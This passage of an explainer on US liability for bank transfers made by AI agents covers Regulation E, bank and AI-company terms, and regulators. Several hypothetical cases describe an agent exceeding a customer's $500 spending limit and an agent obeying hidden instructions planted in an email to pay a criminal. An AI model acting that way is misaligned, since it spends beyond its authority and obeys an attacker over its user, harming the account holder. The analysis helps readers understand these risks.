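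To get a refund, the customer needs to show that someone else started the transfer. The obvious candidate is the AI company, whose servers logged in and sent the order. But the bank can reply that the customer gave the password to that company. For an ordinary mistake, then, the bank seems to win whether the customer or the AI company is considered to have started the transfer.

The customer has a stronger case if they never meant to let the agent pay anyone, for example if they shared a password only so that it could check their balance. The commentary's example is a helper who has both the card and permission to make transfers, and this customer gave no such permission. The regulation's own text helps them less, because it requires only that the customer gave the person access.

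How the agent gets into the account could also matter. With a browser agent, the customer signs in and may never give anyone the password. The bank would then have to argue that control of an open session is itself a means of access, which is plausible but less obvious than it is for a password. If the agent runs entirely on the customer's own computer, perhaps no company received access, and the argument that the customer was using a tool applies again.

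There is also a policy argument against applying the exception to AI agents. The exception presumably exists because customers can judge whether to trust a relative with a card, and banks can't investigate what relatives agreed between themselves. Customers can't judge an AI agent in the same way. Banks can answer that the customer still chose the agent and gave it the task, while the bank only received a payment order. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at a November banking conference discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, since a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

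Lawyers and banks disagree about who should be worried. The Consumer Bankers Association, a bank trade group, warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, but it treats the main questions as open. These include whether a customer who authorizes an agent has "provided" an access device, and what happens if the agent exceeds its authority or is compromised. Kelvin Chen, the association's head of policy, discussed these questions in a public webinar with Eric Goldberg, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

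John Lande, a lawyer at the firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warned banks of the opposite risk in *New Reg E Liability* (2026). He wrote that banks may unwittingly underwrite the risk that agents get transactions wrong. His example is an agent that uses a customer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. He doesn't say the customer would win, and notes that they would have to show they got no benefit from the purchase.

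Two consumer groups, the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America, attended the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium. The association kept participants' comments anonymous, so readers can't tell from its white paper which side either group took. Financial services attorneys predicted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits. Regulators are reportedly examining whether banks are unfairly trying to hold customers liable (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

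### How other laws treat automated tools

Agency law governs what happens when one person acts for another, as when a real estate agent represents a buyer. Most states define agency much as the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, does. Under the Restatement, the relationship arises when "one person (a principal) manifests assent to another person (an agent)" acting for them, and the agent agrees.

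The Consumer Bankers Association says this definition assumes an agent who can understand duties such as loyalty and care. Participants at its symposium disagreed about whether the definition could cover software. As the definition is worded, an AI agent is not a legal agent, but the company behind it might be if the company agreed to act for the customer. The company would then owe the customer those duties. That could support a claim against the company, but wouldn't by itself require the bank to refund anything.

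Agency law also distinguishes between actual and apparent authority. Actual authority is permission the customer gave. Apparent authority exists when the customer's behavior leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent has permission. If a customer tells an agent to spend no more than $500, the agent has no actual authority to spend $4,000, but a seller who can't see the limit might reasonably think it does.

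Although Regulation E mentions only actual authority, its exception for people the customer has granted account access gives the bank most of the protection that apparent authority would. If a customer willingly shares a password and the other person goes far beyond their permission, the customer still bears the loss for transfers made before the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized.

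For credit cards, the $50 cap on a customer's liability doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to do so. The association considers it unclear at best whether a customer gives an AI agent this kind of authority by letting it shop. It also cites a Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use the account. The court held that the cardholder couldn't call the charges unauthorized, because the cardholder had benefited from the arrangement. A customer who keeps what an AI agent bought could face a similar objection.

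The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act deals with software more directly. Most states have adopted this 1999 model law, but New York has not. It defines an electronic agent as "a computer program or an electronic or other automated means" that someone uses to act without a human reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can form a contract for their users "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did.

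That supports the view that an AI agent is the customer's tool, since the user is bound by the contract the software made. But the law mainly determines whether a buyer and seller have a contract. It doesn't divide losses between a customer and a bank, and as a state law it can't take away rights that the federal Act gives consumers. A customer might owe a seller $4,000 under the contract and still argue that the bank shouldn't have released the money.

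### When someone gets access by fraud

The exception doesn't cover a person who got the access device through fraud or robbery. If criminals use a fake AI assistant to collect banking passwords and then empty the accounts, those transfers are unauthorized even though the customers typed in their passwords.

Lande raises a harder version of this argument. He asks whether a customer was fraudulently induced to share their details if they assumed the agent would not buy 260 of anything. Usually the answer is probably no. Fraud normally involves a statement that the speaker knows is false or makes recklessly, and a company can honestly believe in a product that later fails. The customer would have a better argument if the company had advertised a spending limit that it knew didn't work.

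The CFPB's FAQs on electronic transfers support several of these arguments and still appear to be current. In May 2025, the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, withdrew 67 guidance documents. Azel, Olivestone and Zaldivar (2025), in *Withdrawal of Regulatory Guidance, Interpretive Rules, and Other Documents*, say the withdrawn documents on Regulation E covered overdrafts and remittances, which are transfers that consumers send abroad. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, doesn't list the FAQs as withdrawn. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers* page still directed banks to the FAQs in July 2026.

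Even so, the FAQs carry less legal weight than the regulation. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Compliance Aid on Electronic Fund Transfers* (2025), they present what existing rules require and are not rules themselves. Vought also said the CFPB would keep reviewing its guidance, so it could still withdraw the FAQs.

Customers would keep some of the same protection without the CFPB's FAQs, because the rule about fraud and robbery is also in the official commentary. The FAQs go further by applying the rule to a customer who shares login details with a company that a hacker then breaks into. That customer could still argue from the regulation's text that the rule applies, because they never gave the hacker anything, but they would no longer have a closely matching example from the CFPB.

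### Can a bank declare every agent payment authorized?

Under Wells Fargo's Section 15, the bank treats an agent's instructions as if the customer had authorized them. A customer could argue that this is an illegal waiver of their rights because it would relieve the bank of its duty to prove that a transfer was authorized.

Wells Fargo can reply that the clause takes no rights away from customers. If customers who give an agent access already bear the loss under the exception, the clause only restates existing law. The CFPB acknowledges in its FAQ on waivers that a customer may have given someone else actual authority.

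This defense works for transfers the exception covers. It fails when a thief has the password, because the customer never gave the thief access. It also fails once the customer has told the bank to stop accepting an agent's transfers. A clause that made the customer pay in those cases would conflict with the Act.

The demand for proof of revocation also looks vulnerable. Regulation E already stops a bank from making customers contact a merchant before it investigates. By the same logic, a bank shouldn't be able to ignore a customer's clear message withdrawing an agent's permission because the customer has no screenshot from the AI company. The bank could ask for the screenshot as evidence, but it would still have to investigate without one.

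A court would therefore probably enforce the clause in some cases and not in others. The words "subject to applicable law" help the bank, because a judge can read the clause narrowly without finding that the bank broke the law. The wording is less helpful to customers who read that they are responsible for everything their agent does and never file a claim.

The CFPB has recently shown less interest in such clauses. In 2024 it issued a circular on unlawful and unenforceable contract terms, and in January 2025 it proposed a rule against some terms in consumer finance contracts. It withdrew both in May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis's tracker. The ban on waivers still applies because Congress put it in the Act.

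### One $4,000 transfer in six situations

Suppose a customer with a personal checking account types their password into an outside agent's app, and the agent runs on the AI company's servers. In each case below, $4,000 leaves the account by an ordinary electronic transfer, not a wire, and the customer reports the problem to the bank within two business days of learning about it. If the transfer is unauthorized, the customer loses at most $50. If it isn't, they may lose the whole $4,000.

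| What happened | Who pays under the bank's terms? | Who pays under the Act and Regulation E? | How settled is the legal answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread an instruction | Customer | Probably the customer | No ruling, but the main arguments favor the bank |
| The agent exceeded a spending limit | Customer | Probably the customer | Clear for a human helper, untested for AI |
| Planted text steered the agent | Customer | Unclear | Open |
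| A thief used login details stolen from the AI company | Customer, if the law allows it | Bank, except for up to $50 | Fairly settled |
| The customer had revoked access with the AI company only | Customer | Probably the customer | Fairly clear if the AI company counts as the "person" |
| The customer had told the bank, but the agent carried on | Probably the bank, though Wells Fargo could dispute it | Probably the bank, for the full amount | Fairly clear text, untested for AI |

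The second column follows Wells Fargo's terms, except for stolen login details, where it follows Citi's.

### When the agent makes the mistake

In the first case, the customer asks the agent to send their landlord $4,000 for rent and a deposit. The agent finds two landlords among the saved payees and pays the previous landlord. The customer might argue that this was an "incorrect" transfer, which Lande notes is an error that banks must fix. But the mistake was in the order, and the bank sent the right amount to the recipient named there.

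Blaming someone else for the order doesn't help the customer. If the agent was a tool, then the customer paid the wrong landlord. If the AI company made the transfer, it did so with a password the customer had given it. A court could reject both arguments and treat AI agents in some third way, but the regulation doesn't clearly provide one.

In the second case, the customer tells the agent to spend up to $500 on a laptop, and it buys a $4,000 workstation. This is close to the commentary's example of a helper who exceeds their authority. The customer probably bears the entire $4,000, not only the $500 they approved, because the commentary makes them fully liable for the transfer. They also receive a computer, so it is hard to show that they got no benefit. Returning it to the seller may be a better way to recover the money.

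The result could be different if the bank had agreed to enforce the limit. Suppose the agent used a token that the bank had restricted to payments of $500 or less, and the bank let the $4,000 payment through anyway. The customer could argue that they never gave the agent the means to spend more than $500, and that the bank itself made an error. The customer could make neither argument if the limit existed only in the agent's app.

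### When a criminal steers the agent or steals the password

In the third case, the customer asks the agent to pay the bills in their inbox. One email contains a hidden instruction to send $4,000 to a criminal's account, and the agent follows it. Under Wells Fargo's terms, the customer bears the loss unless the law requires otherwise, and it isn't clear whether the law does.

The customer can argue that the criminal started the transfer by writing the instruction that caused it. The criminal had no authority, and the customer never gave them access. The customer can also cite one of the CFPB's examples, in which a hacker breaks into someone's phone and uses its mobile wallet to send money. The CFPB considers that transfer unauthorized, even though the phone's owner had set up the wallet and shared a debit card with its provider.

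The bank can compare the attack to a scam in which the customer pays a fake invoice and gets no refund, and argue that a payment made by the customer's agent should be treated the same way. It can also argue that the AI company, which had the password with the customer's consent, exceeded its authority when its agent obeyed the wrong person.

The better comparison could depend on the details of the attack. Hidden text that takes over the agent looks like hacking, while a convincing invoice with no hidden commands looks like a scam, even if the target was software. Many attacks will be somewhere in between. The customer may also have trouble proving that an attack happened unless the AI company keeps a record of what the agent read.

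The fourth case is much better for the customer. A hacker breaks into the AI company, copies the customer's password and sends himself $4,000. The customer gave access to the AI company but not to the hacker, so the exception shouldn't apply. This closely matches the CFPB's example of login details stolen from a lender. The bank should refund at least $3,950, and a contract clause can't change that.

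In practice, though, the bank may believe the agent made the payment. Evidence of a break-in at the AI company would make the customer's claim much stronger.

The answer is less certain if the thief works for the AI company. The bank could argue that the customer gave access to the company and therefore to its staff. The customer could answer that an employee who steals a password is acting on their own behalf, and that the company's permission to pay bills didn't cover theft.

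### When the customer has already withdrawn permission

In the fifth case, the customer removes their bank account from the agent's app on Monday but doesn't tell the bank. On Wednesday the agent sends $4,000 to a contractor whose bid the customer has already turned down. The agent no longer has actual authority, so the transfer meets the first part of the definition of an unauthorized transfer. But the exception applies until the customer notifies the bank, so the customer probably bears the loss. The contract and the regulation lead to the same result here.

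The customer's best reply is that the bank already knew. Under the eCFR text, a bank can have notice without a report from the customer if it becomes aware of circumstances that make it reasonable to believe an unauthorized transfer may happen. If the agent was connected through a data aggregator, and the aggregator had told the bank that the customer had canceled, the customer would have a serious argument. The outcome would still be uncertain, because this rule concerns the limits on liability, while the exception refers specifically to notice from the customer.

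In the sixth case, the customer also calls the bank on Monday and says that the agent may no longer make transfers. The agent sends the $4,000 on Wednesday anyway. This is close to the problem that Elaine Duffus raised about Wells Fargo's terms. Once the bank has notice, it is fairly clear under the regulation that the transfer is unauthorized, because the exception has ended, the AI company had no authority and the customer got no benefit.

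The customer probably doesn't owe even the first $50, because that liability applies only to transfers made before the bank received notice. The exception in Regulation E has no grace period like the one in Wells Fargo's May terms for human delegates. If the agent had made the transfer an hour after the call, the bank would probably still have to refund it.

The bank would have a better defense if the agent had scheduled the payment before Monday. It could argue that the agent started the transfer while it still had permission, and that the customer should have canceled the scheduled payment too. The bank's defense would also be better if the agent ran on the customer's own laptop with no outside company involved. The only "person" behind the transfer might then be the customer, who told the bank to stop the agent but left it running.

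## What have regulators and lawmakers done?

Nobody with the power to decide most of these cases has done so. The CFPB could settle several without waiting for a lawsuit, for example by adding AI agents to its official commentary on Regulation E, alongside the example of a family member who borrows a debit card. Regulators have, however, started to look at the banks' terms. Banks and fintech companies have also been in court since 2024 over whether a bank must share data with the companies its customers choose.

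### The review of the banks' terms

PYMNTS reported on December 7, 2026, that regulators were taking a "closer look" at whether banks unfairly hold customers liable. A closer look is an early stage. Bank supervision is mostly confidential, so a regulator may question a bank for months and persuade it to change a clause without the public hearing about it.

Two federal agencies have the most direct power over these terms. All six banks have national charters, which makes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) their main supervisor. Their assets are also far above the $10 billion threshold at which the CFPB takes over examinations under most federal consumer laws.

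The simplest legal ground would be the ban on waiving rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, but that reaches only losses that the Act already places on the bank. To challenge a clause about other losses, a regulator would probably turn to the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

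- It causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The second condition would be the hardest to meet. If an agent misreads an instruction and pays the wrong landlord, the bank can argue that the customer could have avoided the loss by paying the rent themselves. That argument is less convincing when hidden text in an email hijacks the agent, because the customer couldn't see the text. But the customer still chose to let the agent make payments after the bank had warned them about doing so.

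Wells Fargo's demand for proof of revocation looks more open to challenge. If a customer told the bank to stop an agent, and the bank refused a refund only because the customer had no proof of having done so, it would be hard to identify a benefit to other customers that outweighed the injury.

A regulator could also call a term deceptive if it leads customers to think they have fewer rights than they do. The CFPB took this approach in its 2024 circular on unenforceable contract terms, which it has since withdrawn. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo could answer that applicable law overrides their terms.

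### The CFPB's reduced role

The CFPB maintains Regulation E, so it is the obvious agency to say how the rule applies to agents, but it has been cutting back. In April 2025, its leaders told staff to halve the number of examinations and gave digital payments a low priority. They also tried to dismiss about 1,500 of roughly 1,700 employees, which led to a long court fight. That July, Congress nearly halved the maximum amount the CFPB can draw from the Federal Reserve.

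The same instructions told examiners to concentrate on banks rather than other financial companies, and on cases with identifiable victims and measurable losses. The CFPB might therefore still look into a case where banks refused legally required refunds to a group of customers who had lost money through agents.

The CFPB seems to have taken no public position on who pays when an AI agent makes a transfer. Its most relevant guidance is still its older guidance on stolen and shared login details.

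### What the OCC tells its examiners

The OCC has issued more on AI than the CFPB, but mostly about AI that banks use themselves. In April 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve revised their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a model that gives wrong results. They left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article objects that banks must now sort out many of the problems themselves.

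The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4 with a guide for its examiners. The OCC's announcement, *Super Intelligence* (2026), describes the guide as a framework for evaluating how banks use "super intelligence" in the normal course of business. The federal government now uses that term for AI, so the guide also covers ordinary software. Schroeder's Reuters article, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026), reports that the OCC called the guidance the first of its kind. Such guidance isn't binding like a rule, but banks usually follow it closely.

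In the guide, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider how AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as operational failures and breaches of the law, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

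That principle would suit outside agents well. An agent that can only read a balance needs fewer controls than one that can empty the account, regardless of how capable either one is. But the guide is about banks' use of AI, and none of its sixteen components covers how to divide losses between a bank and its customers.

The OCC's framework discusses external AI agents under operational resilience, a bank's ability to keep working when something fails. For more consequential or autonomous uses of AI, a bank may document and test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system and recover. This work may also cover external agents "that interact through bank channels", such as a bank's website or app, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

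Morrison Foerster concludes that the guide sets no enforceable standards. Still, an examiner who reads it could ask a bank how it would notice and stop an outside agent that was making bad payments. If asked, Wells Fargo would have to explain how its answer fits with its contract, in which it tells customers that it does not monitor or review what agents do.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the guide's compliance section also states that AI doesn't change a bank's underlying legal obligations. A bank that owes a refund under Regulation E when a thief makes a transfer therefore still owes it when the thief uses software to make the transfer.

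Regulators were already asking banks about AI before the guide came out, but they had other worries. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models. Their questions included whether banks used Chinese technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems. Some regulators feared that cyberattacks or rogue agents could threaten financial stability. A $4,000 payment to the wrong landlord wouldn't threaten that stability, which may be one reason customers' losses got less attention.

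### The states

The umbrella group for state bank regulators has published its own guide to inspecting banks' AI, with the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, mostly smaller ones. None of the six banks that warned their customers has a state charter, so the guide would matter for AI agents mainly if smaller banks copied the large banks' terms.

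State attorneys general can do more about the six banks. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that a state may sue a national bank to enforce valid state laws, even though it can't inspect the bank as a supervisor would. New York's attorney general has sued Citibank over refunds for wire transfers. An attorney general who sues on a state's behalf isn't bound by the arbitration clause that customers accepted.

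In September 2026, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year, and the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Their letter came before JPMorgan, Citi, PNC and Wells Fargo changed their contracts, so it can't be a response to the new terms.

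The Electronic Fund Transfer Act lets states give consumers more protection than federal law does, so a state could in principle cap what customers lose through an AI agent. National banks would probably argue that federal banking law overrides such a cap, and a court might have to decide.

### Bills and lawsuits

There seem to be no reports of a bill or lawsuit aimed at the autumn terms. Members of Congress had already raised the problem. In June, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked about a future in which agents negotiate most transactions with one another. He worried about "the legal certainty of what happens when a payment goes off the rails", according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

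Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee also asked for comments on AI in finance and housing. The National Consumer Law Center's August reply, NCLC (2026), includes a section on how lenders should explain their systems' decisions. The group pointed out that federal law already requires banks to explain why they refuse credit. It also said it was watching how courts apply consumer protection law to companies that use new technology.

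The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which Democrats introduced in 2024 but Congress didn't pass, would have helped some customers who use AI agents. It would have extended the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that a customer makes because of fraud. If an agent made a payment because of text planted in an invoice, the customer would have had a claim whether that counted as hacking the agent or tricking the customer. The act wouldn't have covered an agent that simply misread an invoice.

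The Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for retail banks, also wants lawmakers to act early. In a press release about its white paper, it says consumer protections should develop alongside the technology, "not years after problems emerge". Banks and consumer groups may therefore agree that the law needs clarifying but disagree about whether the customer, the bank or the AI company should bear the loss.

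The attorneys who told Law360 they expected litigation may have to wait for a suitable case. A customer first needs a loss big enough to justify a legal claim. Many customers would then have to arbitrate individually and in private, which produces no ruling that other customers can rely on. A case in small claims court would be public but wouldn't bind other courts either. The first important decision may therefore be more likely to come from a state's lawsuit.

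### A customer's right to their data

Besides asking who pays after an agent has got into an account, a customer may also ask whether the bank can keep the agent out. The closest thing to a federal right to use an agent is Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires a bank to give a consumer, on request, the information it holds about the consumer's account, including transactions and charges, in an electronic form they can use. There are exceptions, such as information the bank collects to prevent fraud.

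The Act defines a consumer as "an individual or an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Congress wrote this in 2010 and presumably had people and companies in mind, not AI. But an AI company whose software fetches a customer's statements can argue that it acts on the customer's behalf and that the bank must therefore give it the data.

Congress made the duty subject to rules from the CFPB, which did not finish one until October 2024. Under that rule, banks with more than $850 million in assets would have had to share data for free with companies their customers authorized. The data would have included balances, upcoming bills and at least two years of transactions. Permission would have lasted up to a year at a time, and a company could have used the data only as reasonably needed to provide what the customer had asked for.

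The 2024 rule wouldn't have given an agent the right to log in with a customer's password. Banks would have had to build outside companies a separate connection that didn't accept customers' login details. JPMorgan's ban on outside logins is therefore compatible with the rule, as long as the bank offers another way to get the data. A bank could also have refused access to a company that posed a real security risk, but only if it had a reasonable basis. JPMorgan's website terms require less, letting it block any agent at its sole discretion.

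### What happened to the 2024 rule

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, joined a Kentucky bank and the state's bankers association in suing the CFPB on the day it released the rule. They argued that Congress had given consumers a right to see their own data, and that the CFPB had turned this into a duty for banks to give that data to technology companies for free.

After the change of administration in 2025, the CFPB stopped defending its own rule and told the federal court in Kentucky that it was unlawful. The Financial Technology Association, a trade group for fintech companies, had by then won permission to defend the rule. In July 2025 the CFPB said it would rewrite the rule instead. In August it asked for comments on who counts as a "representative", whether banks may charge fees, and how to address security and privacy risks.

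On October 29, 2025, the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it finishes this reconsideration. Unless the CFPB had completed a replacement by December 2026, that order still applied then, and banks did not have to comply with the 2024 rule. Customers would also struggle to enforce Section 1033 themselves, because courts have generally not let individuals sue under this part of the Dodd-Frank Act, and banks can argue that the section requires nothing of them without a rule in force.

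For now, an outside agent's access to data depends largely on what the bank agrees to. Most large banks allow some read-only connections, but they can set the price. JPMorgan told data aggregators in July 2025 that it planned to charge them, and Plaid accepted a pricing arrangement that September. Fees could matter more for agents than for older apps, because an agent that looks for better savings rates every day may request data far more often than a budgeting app that updates weekly.

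### Why a right to data isn't a right to move money

Even a fully enforced Section 1033 would leave the October blocks mostly in place, because the section only covers information. A bank can give an agent every transaction since 2024 and still refuse to let it pay a $60 phone bill. Unlike reading a balance, a payment moves money and may leave the bank owing a refund.

Sharing account data and making payments are harder to separate in practice. The 2024 rule also covered the information needed to start a payment, such as account and routing numbers, which a bank could replace with tokens. With this information, a company can ask its own bank to pull money from the customer's account, the way a gym collects its monthly fee. The agent never has to order the payment on the website of the customer's bank. Banks objected to sharing this information, understandably, since it would let some payments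 bypass their blocks.

The European Union's 2015 payments directive gives customers the right to pay through licensed outside companies, which can start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. If a payment was unauthorized, the customer's bank must normally refund it first, and can then recover the money from the outside company if that company was responsible. US law has no general equivalent, so American banks that open their accounts to agents have to settle questions of liability by contract.

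An AI company that ignores a bank's refusal also takes a legal risk. In 2016, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company called Power Ventures broke federal computer crime law by continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the accounts' owners had given permission. A bank could make the same argument against an AI company that keeps logging in with customers' passwords. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned a social network rather than customers' own money, but it suggests that a customer's consent may not be enough.

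### Who does the agent work for?

The banks' case against a broad right of access depends on whether an AI company really represents the customer. A writer in Open Banker tells bank executives that "the AI agent does not work for the consumer." If that is right, the company may not be a "representative acting on behalf of an individual", in which case Section 1033 would give it no right of access. The CFPB asked a similar question in 2025: whether "representative" should cover only those with a duty to put the customer's interests first, as a lawyer or trustee has. Few AI companies are likely to accept such a duty.

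Fintech companies answer that the data belongs to the customer, who should decide who sees it. They point out that Congress listed representatives separately from trustees, which suggests that it didn't mean only people with a trustee's duties. They also argue that customers can't easily switch banks or find better rates if each bank decides which services may read its accounts. This last argument is somewhat persuasive because the large banks earn so much from deposits that pay no interest.

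Banks and AI companies both have reason to describe agents differently when the subject turns to losses. Wells Fargo treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, which fits poorly with the view that agents don't work for customers. AI companies want to be the customer's representative when they ask for data, but have little wish to be one when a customer asks who will repay a lost $4,000. Neither position is strictly contradictory, because Section 1033 and Regulation E use different tests. A company could fail to qualify under Section 1033 as a representative with a right to data and still be, under Regulation E, a person to whom the customer gave a password. The customer would then have no right to insist on using the agent, but would bear the loss if the agent got into the account and made a mistake.

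## Could the AI company or the card network be made to pay?

A customer who can't get a refund from the bank might try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. If the agent paid by card, the customer can also dispute the charge, and the card network's rules help determine whether the merchant, the card issuer or the customer bears the loss.

### The AI companies' terms

OpenAI's personal agents, which it calls dots, can buy things for a ChatGPT user. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, users are responsible for dots' actions and any transactions dots make. Users must also set appropriate limits, monitor their accounts and "promptly raise any errors with the relevant financial institution or payment provider."

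If the agent pays the wrong landlord, OpenAI refers the customer to the bank, whose terms make the customer responsible.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) likewise make users responsible for all "Actions", which include operating software on their behalf. Users accept that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and that they shouldn't rely on them without checking. Few people will check every payment, since they use an agent to pay bills mainly to save themselves work.

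Loyal Agents, a research project on AI agents that act for consumers, surveyed the terms of four AI products, including Google's and xAI's. All four left the risk with the user, and paying for a better plan made no material difference. Switching to another company's product may therefore do little to reduce a customer's risk.

The companies also cap what they would owe. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) sets the cap at $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap works the same way but counts only six months of payments.

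Suppose an agent sends $4,000 to a customer's previous landlord, who won't return it. If the customer has paid OpenAI $20 a month for a year, the cap is:

12 × $20 = $240

Even if the customer wins, they are still out $3,760. The table shows the result at other prices, which are only illustrative.

| Monthly subscription | Most OpenAI would owe | Customer's remaining loss | Most Anthropic would owe | Customer's remaining loss |
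|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | $3,900 | $100 | $3,900 |
| $20 | $240 | $3,760 | $120 | $3,880 |
| $200 | $2,400 | $1,600 | $1,200 | $2,800 |

A liability cap sets the most a customer could recover, but the customer must first prove that the company is liable. Anthropic's terms also disclaim all liability for direct losses.

Both companies' contracts limit their liability only as far as the law allows. California law governs both contracts, and it doesn't let a company excuse itself in advance for fraud or intentional harm. Courts there also generally refuse to enforce a waiver of gross negligence. Misreading a bill would rarely count as gross negligence, but the limit might not protect a company that knew an attack was emptying users' accounts and left the agent running.

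Anthropic's users also agree to cover the company's losses and legal costs arising from their use of the service. If a merchant sued Anthropic over an agent's order, Anthropic could try to recover those costs from the user. OpenAI asks only businesses to agree to cover such costs.

OpenAI requires individual arbitration for most disputes not settled within 60 days. Customers can opt out within 30 days of creating an account, and they can still use small claims court. When the same lawyers bring at least 25 similar claims within 90 days, one arbitrator can hear up to 50 of them together for one set of fees. Perplexity's terms, as tracked by ConductAtlas, also let users opt out of arbitration.

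Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause, and customers must sue in San Francisco. A $4,000 claim is small enough for small claims court there, but suing is much less convenient for a customer in Ohio than for one who lives nearby.

### Contract, negligence and product liability

To win a contract claim, the customer must show that the company broke a promise. Both companies provide their services "as is", so their general terms contain few promises the customer could rely on. A particular feature may come with more promises.

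OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13 so that its agents could pay by card. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for merchants, explains that a user approves a particular merchant, amount and set of items. The Wallet must request approval again if a key detail changes. If it charged $4,000 after the user approved $400, the user could argue that OpenAI had broken this commitment, though OpenAI would probably still invoke its liability cap.

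To win a negligence claim, the customer would have to prove that the AI company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the loss. Because even careful companies' agents make mistakes, the customer would need evidence of carelessness beyond the mistake itself, such as evidence that competitors used a well-known defense against prompt injection and this company didn't.

Even then, the claim might fail under the economic loss rule, which in many states stops people from suing for negligence to recover purely financial losses that a contract covers. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2022 against a homeowner who accused Wells Fargo of mishandling his request to change the terms of his loans.

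In 2024, a passenger won a negligence claim against Air Canada after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada was held liable for information about its own fares, and the decision doesn't bind US courts.

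Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The customer would not have to prove carelessness, which is the hardest part of a negligence claim. However, courts disagree about whether software is a product, and product liability law generally covers injuries and damaged property, not money missing from an account. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but that case concerned a teenager's death.

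No bank customer seems to have publicly tried any of these claims over an agent's bad payment. Amazon sued Perplexity in 2025 over a shopping agent, accusing the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when its Comet browser is shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The case may decide where agents can shop, but not who repays users for an agent's mistakes.

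### When Regulation E binds a company other than the bank

Section 1005.14 of Regulation E could help customers. It covers a company that provides an electronic transfer service but doesn't hold the customer's account. The company must follow Regulation E itself if it issues an access device for that account and has no agreement with the bank about the access. The official commentary gives the example of an institution that issues a code for ordering transfers by phone from an account held elsewhere.

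When a customer shares a password with an outside agent, the AI company usually has no agreement with the bank. It is less clear whether the company has issued an access device. The bank issued the password, and the AI company only stores and uses it. The customer could argue that the login for the agent's app is a new means of access, because anyone signed in to the app can tell the agent to move money. This fits the broad definition of an access device, but a court might doubt that the login for a general-purpose assistant is much like a code for ordering transfers.

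A customer who won this argument could be in a much better position than one with a claim against the bank. The bank makes no error when it pays the landlord named in the agent's order. But the AI company got its instructions from the customer, so choosing the wrong landlord could be its own error, which Regulation E would require it to correct.

The $240 cap shouldn't matter in that case, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's ban on waivers applies to a consumer's agreement with anyone, including an AI company. A customer who wins a lawsuit under the Act can also recover reasonable lawyers' fees, which makes it more practical to sue over $4,000.

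Where the provision applies, it has a drawback for customers, because it relieves the bank of most of its Regulation E duties for transfers made through the other company. The bank must still list the transfers on statements and help with an investigation. If a hacker took over a customer's agent and used it to empty the account, the bank could argue that the AI company owed the refund.

There seem to be no reports of anyone using Section 1005.14 against an AI company. An AI company could also avoid the section by making an agreement with the bank, so it is most likely to matter for agents that the banks have refused to deal with.

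### How card networks treat a disputed purchase

A customer disputes a card purchase with the card's issuer, usually a bank. The issuer may credit the customer and take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback, which the merchant can contest. The issuer treats the purchase as possible fraud if the customer denies authorizing it, and as a dispute with the seller if the customer accepts the purchase but says the goods were wrong.

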